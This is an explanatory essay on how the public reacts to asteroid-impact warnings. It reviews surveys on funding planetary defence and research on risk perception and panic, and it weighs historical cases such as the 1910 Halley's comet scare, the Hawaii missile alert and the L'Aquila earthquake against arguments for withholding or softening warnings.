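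British opinion is similar. YouGov found in 2022 that 57% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for asteroid strikes, more than twice the share who considered an asteroid one of the most likely causes of extinction. For bees dying out, 72% wanted plans, while 16% considered it one of the most likely causes. People evidently want governments to prepare for some dangers they consider unlikely.

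The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman studied this gap in 2019. He had 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs, and an asteroid impact ranked as the second least likely, as Melamed and colleagues note. His respondents were well informed about how many people each risk kills, with a correlation of 0.82 between their judgements and the actual death rates. But these judgements explained little about which risks they wanted the government to reduce. Their views on which victims deserved protection, and on what the government ought to do, explained much more. By this account, people can want asteroid defence because they think it is the state's job, even if they are not worried.

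### The 2023 survey experiment

The fullest study of public opinion about asteroid defence is an online survey that Melamed and colleagues ran on 25 February 2023. Its 2,971 respondents were split almost evenly between Britain and the United States. About half called themselves liberal and only a fifth conservative, so the sample is probably further left than the population of either country.

Each respondent first read one of five short texts, assigned at random. One described planetary defence. Three others added that it would help the space industry, national security or the country's prestige, and the last said that it would take money from other programmes. Overall, 53% of respondents then said that funding should stay at its present level, 35% wanted more and 12% wanted less. The texts made little difference. The one that mentioned industry raised support by 0.14 of a point on a five-point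 scale, and the one that mentioned security raised it by 0.09, after adjustment for other factors.

Respondents also divided an imaginary disaster budget among several hazards, and gave planetary defence about 10.5% of it. If the budget were $20 billion, that would be $2.1 billion, or 15 times the $138 million that NASA requested for planetary defence in 2023. This share is more likely to reflect how people divide money among listed options, which they tend to do fairly evenly, than a strong demand for action, because most of the same people had just declined to ask for more funding. An even split among ten hazards would give each of them 10%.

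When respondents divided the budget again at the end of the survey, they gave planetary defence about three percentage points more, taking most of it from infectious diseases. Melamed and colleagues suggested that people had learned about the subject during the survey. But respondents may just have had asteroids on their minds after answering so many questions about them. If so, heavy news coverage might also raise support for planetary defence spending for a while, even among people it does not frighten.

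The survey also asked how likely an asteroid impact was within the respondent's lifetime. Melamed and colleagues treated the lowest option, "less than 1%", as the most accurate, but more than half of respondents chose a higher one. People who trusted scientists less tended to give higher estimates, and people who gave higher estimates were more in favour of spending. Melamed and colleagues write in one passage that the data did not support the link between estimates and views on spending, but their statistical results and conclusion do support it.

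Some of the respondents who seemed to exaggerate the risk may have been thinking of smaller asteroids. For asteroids wider than 140 metres, "less than 1%" is correct by Nugent and colleagues' estimate of about 0.65% per lifetime. For one the size of 2024 YR4, Farnocchia's interval of 5,000 years between impacts gives a chance of about 1.4% over 71 years, while the rate used in the Palermo Scale gives about one in three.

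The link between estimates of the risk and support for spending was weak. Each step up the probability scale went with an increase of 0.077 points in support for funding, so support differed by less than 0.4 points out of five between "less than 1%" and "greater than 75%". The correlation also does not show that higher estimates led to more support, because people who already favoured asteroid defence may have given higher odds to match. Men gave much lower estimates of the risk than other respondents but were slightly more in favour of funding.

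Opinions about how to deflect an asteroid were stronger. Each respondent rated three imaginary missions, in which the researchers randomly varied three features: whether several countries took part or one acted alone, whether the launch came early or late, and whether the mission used a nuclear explosive or a kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's course by hitting it. The results imply the following average ratings, where 3 is neutral:

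| Mission | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Several countries, kinetic impactor, early launch | 3.99 |
| The same, but one country acts alone | 3.43 |
| The same as the first, but with a late launch | 3.41 |
| The same as the first, but with a nuclear explosive | 3.34 |
| One country, nuclear explosive, late launch | 2.20 |

In the table, a mission with one unpopular feature still scores above 3, and the rating falls to about 2.8 only when a mission has two. Melamed and colleagues were therefore wrong to conclude that a mission needed all three preferred features to keep public support. Their mistake probably came from the average for all nuclear missions, which is below 3 because many of them were also late or involved only one country.

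Respondents disliked the nuclear option even though the background information had stressed its efficiency. They preferred an early launch despite the greater risk of wasting a mission on an asteroid that would have missed Earth. This is some evidence that the public, left to itself, would not choose the most drastic defence. But respondents were calmly judging hypothetical missions, and Melamed and colleagues acknowledged that fear might override such calculations in a real emergency.

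The survey took place one day before astronomers discovered 2023 DW, an asteroid that made headlines the following month with odds of one in several hundred of hitting Earth. If the researchers had questioned the same people again in March, they could have compared answers from before and after the coverage, a comparison that is missing for every other scare.

### Dread and probability neglect

Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar or deadly they were. Most of the ratings fell into two groups. One, which they called dread, covered how catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable a hazard seemed. The other covered how new, invisible or poorly understood it seemed. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to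 regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

Slovic discussed asteroids in a 2007 book chapter, *Perception of Risk from Asteroid Impact*. It is hard to predict from his two groups of qualities how people will react to asteroids. A large impact would be catastrophic and nobody chooses to be exposed to it, which should produce dread. But it is a natural event, with no company or government to blame, and natural hazards tend to trouble people less than man-made ones. Morrison, Chapman and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Impacts and the public* that concern about a hazard is not proportional to the deaths it causes and changes from year to year.

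Dread might also make people pay less attention to the odds. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one experiment, participants said how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical (median) answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
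| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When only money was at stake, people paid 18 times as much to avoid the near-certain loss as the unlikely one. They paid less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as an unlikely one. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that when an outcome is emotional, people respond to the mere possibility of it. In another experiment, most people preferred a certain $50 to a certain kiss from their favourite film star, but most preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money.

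The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on these results in *Probability Neglect* (2002). The term describes people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is. In his experiment, law students said what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold higher risk raised their offers by much less than tenfold, especially when the cancer was described in gruesome terms. Sunstein feared that such reactions would lead voters to demand excessive regulation after a frightening event, though he also considered fear itself a real harm that governments may try to reduce.

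If probability neglect applied fully to asteroids, readers would have been about as frightened by 2024 YR4 at a 1% chance of impact as at 3%, and a later fall to 0.1% would have hardly reassured them. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Probability neglect could explain the weak link between estimated odds and support for spending in the 2023 survey, but so could Friedman's explanation that people judge a policy mainly by their values.

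The psychological evidence has weaknesses too. In 2018 a large project called Many Labs 2 repeated the kiss experiment with thousands of people and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock experiment, but in 2010 Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov had offered a different explanation for such results. They argued that people can easily multiply $20 by 1% but have no obvious way to multiply a shock by 1%, so they may neglect the odds even for things that arouse little emotion. However, Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz found in 2014 that people choosing between drugs often ignored the odds of side effects, and took more account of the odds when the same choices involved equivalent sums of money. The safest conclusion is that people often respond too little to differences between small probabilities, though it is less certain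 that fear is the reason.

### When people ignore a small risk

People also do the opposite and treat a small risk as zero. Melamed and colleagues cite research on why households fail to prepare for floods and other disasters. Many underestimate the danger or think only a few years ahead. Others copy their neighbours or assume the government has already made them safe.

Laboratory studies have found similar behaviour. In a 1977 study by Slovic and his colleagues, people were more willing to insure against likely small losses than unlikely large ones, even when the average cost was the same. They seemed to disregard risks below some threshold.

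Both reactions can appear in the same experiment. In 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had people bid real money for insurance. When the chance of a loss was 1%, many participants bid nothing, while others bid several times the average loss. An average bid would have hidden both groups. A poll on asteroids could likewise show mild concern overall even if most people were indifferent and a minority were very frightened.

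Whether people ignore a small risk or overreact to it depends partly on how they learn about it. In a 2004 study of gambles by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev, participants who read the odds acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. Others learned the odds by pressing buttons and seeing what they won, and they gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many never encountered one. Nobody alive has seen an asteroid destroy a city, so experience suggests that the risk is zero, but a news report describes the risk and gives the odds. The same person could therefore ignore asteroids for years and then react strongly to a headline.

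A risk can also seem more worth acting on when it is stated over a longer period, because the probability is larger. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of dying on a single car journey was about 1 in 3.5 million. They told others the same risk over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. In the first group, 10% expected to wear seat belts more often, against 39% in the second. Support for a law requiring protection was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

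People also need comparisons to make sense of a small probability. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman found in 2001 that people reacted much the same way to a chemical plant whether its yearly risk of killing someone was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They distinguished between these levels only when they had detailed comparisons with more familiar risks. Their indifference to the odds can be explained without strong emotion.

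These findings suggest that reactions to 2024 YR4 would have varied widely. The comparison with a hydrogen bomb made the danger vivid, and 3% was well above the odds that people usually dismiss. But the possible impact was almost eight years away, most readers lived far from where the asteroid could have hit, and they could do nothing about it themselves. Strong worry was most likely among people who lived along the possible impact corridor and had seen a map of it. A poll in those countries in February 2025 would have been the best way to check this.

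## Do people panic when warned of a catastrophe?

People can worry about an asteroid for weeks without panicking, in the sense of losing their judgement and concern for others. No whole city has yet had reason to flee during an impact scare, so the evidence about panic comes from fires, air raids, a false missile alert and two famous stories of mass terror.

### What field studies found

The Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, has studied floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and other disasters for decades and has found that people rarely lose control. In *Panic* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke quotes the centre's co-founder, Enrico Quarantelli, who could recall only "a very few marginal instances of anything that could be called panic behavior" from nearly 700 field studies. Mawson (2005) also concluded that mass panic is uncommon in combat, air raids, fires and disasters,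 and that people more often help one another.

In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in a room with three exits when it broke out. Norris Johnson, who studied the fire, found that most of them queued calmly at the two side exits. Once smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not fight their way past weaker people. Clarke argues that more people would have survived if they had felt the urgency sooner, so too little alarm probably did more harm than too much.

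Johnson also studied a crush that the public took for a stampede. It killed 11 people before a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979. About 25 people fell, and those around them formed a cordon to protect them. But some 8,000 people were waiting, and those further back kept pushing because they did not know what had happened.

People who say they panicked often mean only that they were very frightened. After an airliner slid off the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999 and caught fire, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard, one survivor told investigators that "panic set in". He then described how he and several other men had tried to widen a hole in the fuselage, and how he had let a flight attendant and at least six other people out before him.

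*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) distinguishes two meanings of "panic": extreme and groundless fear, and flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave young children behind. Strong fear is common in disasters, but this kind of flight is rare, usually involves a handful of people and is soon over. Clarke's explanation is that people still follow the rules of everyday life in an emergency, including the rule to help whoever is nearest.

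This evidence has weaknesses. Most of these accounts come from survivors, and people who were pushed aside may not have lived to describe it. Clarke admits that, without a full survey of disasters, there are no statistics on how rare panic is. The finding also depends partly on a strict definition of panic, since a researcher who thinks it sensible to run from a fire will not count running as panic, however wild it looked. But people who issue warnings mainly need to know whether the public will trample or desert one another, and researchers have seldom seen this.

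### When people do flee

*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four conditions that must usually coincide before people panic:

- They expect a confined space to trap them at any moment.
- Their escape routes seem to be closing fast.
- Flight looks like the only way to survive.
- Nobody is there to help.

To panic, people must also have some hope of escape. Quarantelli notes that sailors in a sunken submarine and miners in a collapsed pit do not panic, because they see no way out. By contrast, the US government's survey of wartime bombing recorded some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm, although it found little chaos in German and Japanese cities overall.

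In Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 people in a football stadium with locked exits, and 130 people died. Clarke objects to calling this a panic because the word shifts blame from the police and the locked exits to the victims. He is right about the blame, but people probably did flee, and the conditions there were close to those on the list.

If an asteroid impact were announced years ahead, none of these conditions would exist for most of that time. They could arise shortly before impact if many people put off leaving and traffic blocked the roads, or if astronomers found the asteroid only days ahead.

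### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that they should take shelter and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, according to *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019). Tension with North Korea made the message believable, and a real missile would have arrived within about 15 minutes. A member of Congress tweeted at 8:19 that the alert was false, according to Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust*. But local officials believed they needed federal approval to cancel it, and the agency did not send a correction to phones until 8:45.

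Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, collected media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning, and counted what they said they had done:

| Response | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Tried to shelter in the building they were in | 43 |
| Tried to leave a building to shelter elsewhere | 15 |
| Left an open space to find shelter | 12 |
| Called or texted to warn others | 23 |
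| Called or texted to express their feelings | 22 |
| Packed emergency supplies | 17 |
| Gathered their family | 16 |
| Did not know what to do | 18 |
| Did nothing | 16 |

Fifty-one people said they were afraid when asked how they had felt, 21 said they panicked and 13 said they were calm. Another 25 mentioned seeing other people run. But running for shelter from a missile is sensible, and none of the responses Gissing and Avci report involved shoving past other people or deserting them.

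DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed people about the same morning. Most did not take shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They first looked for confirmation in the news, on social media and from each other, which disaster researchers call "milling". Gissing and Avci's results also suggest that fewer than half went straight for shelter. Gissing and Avci counted 136 people who took protective action, but that total includes phone calls and packing. The three categories about shelter add up to 70, or about a third of the sample.

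Neither sample represents Hawaii as a whole. Reporters prefer vivid stories, so their coverage should make panic look more common than it was. DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and e-mail.

A false warning can do harm even when there is no panic. Researchers at UC Irvine (2019) analysed 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii. Anxiety in the tweets rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear, and stayed high in some users for at least two days. DeYoung and colleagues also found lingering signs of traumatic stress. In the tweets that Murthy and colleagues read, people first tried to find out whether the alert was real. After the correction, some asked how anyone could shelter from a missile, or why they should believe the next warning.

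The false alert in Hawaii is good evidence that people can believe they will die within minutes without turning on one another. It is weaker evidence about whether people would flee, because hardly anyone could have left the islands in 15 minutes. Seven of the people who did nothing thought nothing could be done, and on Quarantelli's account, people are unlikely to flee when they see no escape. The University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons* contrasts the alert with a hurricane, for which people can have days to prepare. An asteroid warning would probably be more like a hurricane warning, since people in the danger zone could get away.

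### The "War of the Worlds" broadcast

On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast a radio play by Orson Welles in which simulated news reports described Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers described a nation in terror. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, supported this account in his 1940 book *The Invasion from Mars*. Origins' *Orson Welles’s “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast* says he estimated that six million people listened, that 1.7 million of them took the play for real news, and that 70% of those became scared. That is about 1.2 million people, a fifth of the audience. Quarantelli says only 12% of the audience gave the play any credence, but Cantril's figures imply that 28% did.

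The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in Slate (2013) that the play fooled almost nobody. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% were listening to Welles. None of them said they were listening to a news broadcast. If Cantril's proportions were right, about 28 of the roughly 100 households listening should have mistaken the play for news, although some may have answered the phone before the Martians landed in the story.

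Cantril relied heavily on a survey taken six weeks after the broadcast, when newspapers had already widely reported the panic. The survey's estimate of the audience was more than twice as large as any other. He also counted people as having panicked if they said the play had frightened, disturbed or excited them. According to The Daily Beast, Schwartz's later book on the broadcast says that Cantril "deliberately oversampled people frightened by the broadcast".

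Still, "almost nobody" is probably too strong. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) describes how Herta Herzog, a researcher on the project behind Cantril's book, interviewed frightened listeners within weeks of the broadcast and paid close attention to whether they had "checked up" on what they heard. Paul Lazarsfeld, the project's director, was more interested in scared listeners' failure to check than in their panic. Many people in Hawaii, 80 years later, did check within minutes.

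Cantril's colleagues also investigated a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock, and found that it was false. Six New York hospitals had no record of any cases due to the broadcast. The historian W. Joseph Campbell writes in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* that newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries, and that news agencies inferred widespread fear from a few scattered anecdotes. According to Quarantelli, Cantril's descriptions of people fleeing came from such press reports, not from his survey.

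The 1938 radio broadcast of "The War of the Worlds" frightened some people, but the evidence for mass flight proved unreliable when checked. Pooley and Socolow think newspapers exaggerated the panic to discredit radio, which was taking their advertising. Schwartz doubts that motive because newspaper sales rose along with radio's popularity.

Researchers later studied a similar broadcast in Sweden much more carefully. A radio station aired a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident that had sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. But a systematic survey described by Quarantelli found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

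### Halley's comet in 1910

The alarm over Halley's comet is a closer precedent for an asteroid scare, because astronomers started it and it had months to grow. On 7 February 1910, scientists at Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin announced that they had detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the comet's tail. Earth was due to pass through the tail in May. The French astronomer Camille Flammarion told the New York Times that the gas could in theory "snuff out all life on the planet". He did not call this likely, and other astronomers in the same article dismissed it, but the headline was "Comet's Poisonous Tail".

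Distillations' *The Comet Panic of 1910, Revisited* argues that the panic was real. Some German farmers did not plant their crops, and some borrowers stopped repaying their loans. People papered over their keyholes or lowered themselves into wells, and reports from at least four countries blamed suicides on the comet. The article does not say how many farmers or borrowers did this. It does say that a Los Angeles broker sold "comet insurance" to at least 50 customers at 25 cents a week, which is little evidence of mass terror in a large city.

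Some of the most dramatic stories were probably false. The Space Review's *Comet Madness*, a review of a book by Richard Goodrich, gives two examples distributed by the Associated Press, one about a Californian who tried to crucify himself and another about an Oklahoma posse that rescued a woman from a cult about to sacrifice her. Neither story appeared in the local newspapers. Goodrich also describes suicides, but accepts that the hysteria was isolated and writes that "for many, if not most humans, the comet was a marvel".

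Heavy coverage could also coincide with curiosity. In the week before the closest approach of Halley's Comet in 1910, New Zealand newspapers printed 629 articles that mentioned it, according to *Halley's Comet Over New Zealand In 1910* (2026). People in one town leaned out of their windows before dawn to see it, and the prime minister got up at 3 a.m. Lecturers gave about 25 talks on it in May alone. One writer reassured readers that the comet's tail would affect Earth about as much as a spider's web affects an elephant. However, people who wrote to newspapers about their observations were probably keener and less frightened than most.

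*The Fear of Halley's Comet Visit in 1910 is Preserved* (Méndez and Acosta-Colón, 2024) describes a drawing, found deep in a Puerto Rican cave, of a comet above a tomb, with the name Fernando Colón and the date 23 May 1910. Census records point to a 15-year-old who lived about six miles away, and Méndez suspects that people hid in the cave to escape gas from the comet's tail. This is possible, but the date is four days after Earth met the tail, and the drawing could equally record a teenager's outing. Méndez and Acosta-Colón say that little evidence of local reactions survives outside the press.

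Even if the reports are right, hiding in a cave was not panic. Someone who wrongly believes that poison gas is coming acts sensibly by taking shelter, and someone who brings the family along still cares about others. Much of the behaviour that people now laugh at, such as sealing keyholes, was also a reasonable precaution based on a false belief. The suicides are much more serious, but the reports do not show how many of those people would have lived without the comet.

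### The Heaven's Gate deaths

A rumour that a spacecraft was behind comet Hale-Bopp contributed to the 39 Heaven's Gate suicides of 1997. The rumour had spread for months despite scientists' efforts to correct it, and Alan Hale, one of the comet's discoverers, had warned of such a danger. Boslough and colleagues conclude that misinformation about near-Earth objects has killed far more people than impacts have.

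A small group planned these deaths as a ritual and welcomed the supposed spacecraft, so this was not mass panic. But asteroid warnings reach millions of people, and a survey that found the public calm could easily miss the few who hold similar beliefs.

### A warning that lasts for years

Most research on panic covers the hours around a sudden, local disaster. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, limits his summary of the findings to that period, and *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003) calls panic rare "at least in the United States". An asteroid warning could be very different. Haddaji (2019), in *International Planetary Defense*, notes that astronomers may detect a threatening asteroid decades before it could hit, and they might be able to name the region at risk long before then. At a 2017 conference exercise, Haddaji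 watched scientists ask journalists whether to expect mass panic. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, study this fear among those in charge.

The closest real case, asteroid 2024 YR4, stayed at level 3 on the Torino Scale for less than a month. Any claim about how a longer warning would affect migration and prices is therefore conjecture.

People with years to prepare would have no reason to flee in panic. Those with savings and jobs they could do elsewhere could leave early and in good order, while people who were poor, elderly or dependent on local land might have to stay. Haddaji notes that officials might move large numbers of people for an impact that never came. A deflection mission that only partly worked might also shift the impact to a place that nobody had evacuated.

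People who are warned might just as easily stay where they are for too long. Nevado del Ruiz, a Colombian volcano, had been quiet for so long that local people called it the "Sleeping Lion", and many found the danger hard to accept. In 1985 its mudflows buried the town of Armero and killed more than 20,000 people.

House prices would probably fall late. When the chance of an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1%, a city on the centre line of its possible impact corridor had roughly a 1 in 6,500 chance of damage. A buyer who considered only the expected loss of the building would have taken less than $50 off the price of a $300,000 house. If the impact had become certain and astronomers had narrowed the corridor to 1,000 kilometres, the city's chance of damage would have risen to about 10%, and the discount would have risen to $30,000.

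Real prices could fall much sooner and further than this, because buyers would also fear for their lives and might pay little attention to the odds. Banks might refuse a 25-year mortgage on a house that could be destroyed in eight years. If the asteroid then missed, buyers would profit at the expense of people who had sold cheaply. Boslough and colleagues expect a real impact threat to create winners and losers, which would make any response political. The unplanted fields and unpaid loans of 1910 are the nearest precedent, but nobody knows how common they were.

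Sarah DeYoung, who led the Hawaii survey, told the University of Georgia that false alarms do not generally make people ignore later warnings. But her respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than another missile warning. Planetary defence scientists worry that frequent asteroid warnings would dull the public's response, according to Haddaji. A forecast that changed for ten years might also dull it, or people might get used to revisions, as they do with weather forecasts. A long wait would also leave more time for people to check the facts and for rumours like the one about Hale-Bopp to spread.

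## Is it safer to delay or soften a warning?

Officials who expect the public to panic may say little, delay a warning, or understate the danger. Since people rarely panic, these officials may be trying to prevent a panic that would not have happened, and their silence can itself do harm. But warnings also have drawbacks, and in 2003 an American policy analyst argued that the public should never hear some asteroid warnings.

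### Elite panic

Clarke and his colleague Caron Chess coined the term "elite panic" for how people who run governments, companies and emergency services behave during a disaster. They proposed that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Elites who fear panic tend to withhold information or try too hard to control people.

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 is an example of withholding. Clarke writes that the power company's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". Hurricane Katrina is an example of overcontrol. After the storm flooded New Orleans in 2005, Louisiana's governor moved emergency workers from search and rescue to stopping looters while people still needed rescuing.

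False reassurance can also weaken later warnings. The US Army said no chemicals could escape while it destroyed its old chemical weapons. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army then said nobody nearby had been in danger. Clarke cites University of Arizona researchers who found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and he fears these people might not believe the Army during a serious leak.

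These examples show that some officials conceal dangers, but it is harder to show why. In *Fear of Fear*, the risk consultants Sandman and Lanard (2003) argue that officials often mistake ordinary precautions for panic and also fear criticism for frightening people. A power company has an interest in hiding its mistakes, however it expects the public to react. Sandman and Lanard later wrote that officials who knew a tsunami might be crossing the Indian Ocean in 2004 gave no warning because they feared panic. But that ocean had no tsunami warning system at the time, so fear of panic was at most one of several causes.

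The official response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which Clarke and Chess studied themselves, can also be explained another way. The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble* reports that the federal Centers for Disease Control judged one letter dangerous only to the people who opened it. Its experts had never examined the letter, which the FBI held, and relied on conference calls and news reports. Postal workers then developed suspicious sores. The agency may have offered reassurance out of ignorance rather than fear of the public.

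Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which seems right. They chose cases to illustrate an idea, and nobody seems to have counted how often officials who expect panic go on to hide something. The term "elite panic" is also a little unfair. Disaster researchers insist on a strict definition of panic when they study the public, and a calm executive who plays down an accident does not meet it. Asteroid cases provide little evidence either way. NASA withheld its map of where 2024 YR4 might land, but said it did so because the map would mislead people.

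### The case for keeping an impact secret

At a scientific meeting in Denver in February 2003, Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, argued for secrecy if nobody could intercept an asteroid or evacuate the people at risk. He reasoned that a warning would then save no one but still cause distress and disruption. *Preparing for The Big One* (Amos, 2003) reports his conclusion that "ignorance for the populace is bliss". He also worried about how governments would react, and The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* quotes his fear of policy-makers "scurrying around before the thing actually hits".

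A year later Sommer extended the argument to false alarms, according to Morrison's conference notes, *NEO News (02/27/04) Planetary Defense Part 3* (2004). He said that even a tiny fall in world output from them would outweigh the direct benefits of reducing the asteroid hazard. A rough calculation shows how this could be true. World output in 2004 was about $44 trillion, so a loss of one part in 10,000 would have been $4.4 billion. Chapman estimated that asteroids of 1 to 3 kilometres kill hundreds of people a year on average. If that meant 300 deaths, preventing them all would be worth $1.5 billion a year at $5 million per life.

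The assumed loss is the weak point, because nobody seems to have measured any fall in output from an impact scare. In his doctoral dissertation, Sommer (2004) included the public's response in a cost-benefit model and varied its size to see whether his conclusions held. He complained, with some justification, that analysts often ignore uncertain costs, but varying the size of the response does not show that it is large. His argument that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them has held up better, since astronomers who depend on public money for their surveys do have an interest in public concern.

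Sommer suggested three ways to reduce the harm from false alarms: control the information, restrict the surveys, or demonstrate a working defence. He thought a defence could be valuable even if it did not work. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles calmed Israelis and helped keep Israel out of the fighting, though by his account they never intercepted an Iraqi missile. An asteroid defence would make sense as a remedy for false alarms only if it were cheap and safe.

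### The replies to Sommer

Clarke said at the same meeting that he would want to know, and "it's not up to some bureaucrat to keep that from ...". Sommer's calculation gives almost no value to what people might do with their remaining time, such as going home to their families.

Clarke also argued that people could do something about many impacts. An asteroid would probably land in the sea, and SpaceDaily's *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003) reports his suggestion that governments could move people inland before the wave arrived. Sommer had excluded cases where evacuation was possible, so this does not refute him, but it leaves very few cases to which his strict argument applies. Chapman told the meeting that spacecraft could push an asteroid off course, given time, but that a comet would be harder to deal with because there might be only a few months' notice. Even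 then, a small group of officials would need to ask people outside the group before they could be sure that nothing would help.

The practical objection to delaying or softening a warning is that the data are public. In January 2004, a survey telescope recorded four positions of a new object, temporarily named AL00667, within about an hour. An employee of the Minor Planet Center, the office that Marsden ran, posted the object's predicted path on a public web page without realising that it implied an impact. Within an hour, a European amateur, Reiner Stoss, noticed that the object was predicted to become 40 times brighter in a day. Brightness varies with the inverse square of distance, so the object would be about six times closer. Alan Harris worked out that an asteroid on this path would hit Earth the next day.

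Marsden and his colleague then tried to soften the forecast. According to Chapman's account in Morrison (2004), *NEO News (02/19/04) Short warning times (and how to deal with them)*, Marsden replaced the path with one on which the object was moving away, and an hour later his colleague replaced that with a near miss. Neither had new data, and all three paths fitted the four positions. The office's policy was to keep such observations private, so JPL did not receive them until about an hour and three-quarters after Harris raised the alarm. One JPL expert then put the chance of impact at around one in four.

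Brian Warner, an amateur astronomer in Colorado, ruled out an impact by pointing his telescope where the object would have to be if it were going to hit Earth and finding nothing there. The episode lasted less than half a day, and no newspaper reported it. Marsden thought astronomers had wasted the evening talking when they needed observations. Chapman asked why the data had stayed private while people were discussing the threat in a public chatroom. The International Astronomical Union's working group recommended that experts everywhere get the raw data immediately in such cases.

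In 2007 NASA also declined to distribute a report on planetary defence, but the report soon leaked to a private campaign group, according to Secrecy News' *NASA Tries, Fails to Withhold Planetary Defense Report*.

Dye (2003), in *The Time Is Now*, reported that Sommer angered so many people merely by proposing secrecy that he stopped giving interviews. A commentary carried by SpaceDaily complained that conspiracy theorists were delighted because an expert seemed to have confirmed what they had always said.

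### The L'Aquila earthquake

The best-known test of official reassurance comes from the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. By March of that year the city had felt small tremors for months, and a local man with home-made equipment was predicting a large earthquake. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, arranged for leading earthquake experts to meet there on 31 March. In a telephone call that police recorded, he described the meeting as a "media operation" to calm people.

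The experts correctly concluded that a series of small tremors was not a sure sign of a large earthquake. But Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said publicly that there was no danger and that scientists had assured him the situation was "favourable". The Times' *The dangers of 'don't worry'* (2011) places these statements at a press conference after the meeting, though De Bernardinis had recorded his most notorious interview shortly before the meeting. The article puts the chance of an imminent major earthquake at about 2%, roughly a hundred times the town's normal level.

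At about 11 p.m. on 5 April, a strong shock hit. Local people traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor, but some families remembered the reassurance and stayed inside. The main earthquake struck at about 3:30 a.m. and killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over what they had told the public, not for failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

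The reassurance probably did not cause most of the deaths. The first court linked it to 29 victims, largely based on what relatives remembered of the victims' decisions that night, and the appeal court held De Bernardinis responsible for only some of those deaths. Most of the others who died might have been asleep indoors whatever he had said. But even a few deaths caused by reassurance are worse than some anxious nights.

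An official who dismisses 2% risks will be right 49 times in 50, and may conclude that reassurance works. The chance of impact from 2024 YR4 peaked slightly higher than that, and anyone who had said there was no danger would have seemed wise by the end of February 2025. But people in L'Aquila could have taken the simple precaution of leaving home that night, whereas nobody needed to leave home in February 2025 because of an asteroid due in 2032. Soft wording would do the most harm if astronomers found an asteroid only a few days before it might hit, when people near the possible impact site would have to decide whether to leave.

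### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Tornadoes provide the best evidence, because American forecasters issue thousands of warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected death toll was 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. They did not observe how people responded to the warnings, so unmeasured differences between places might explain part of the effect.

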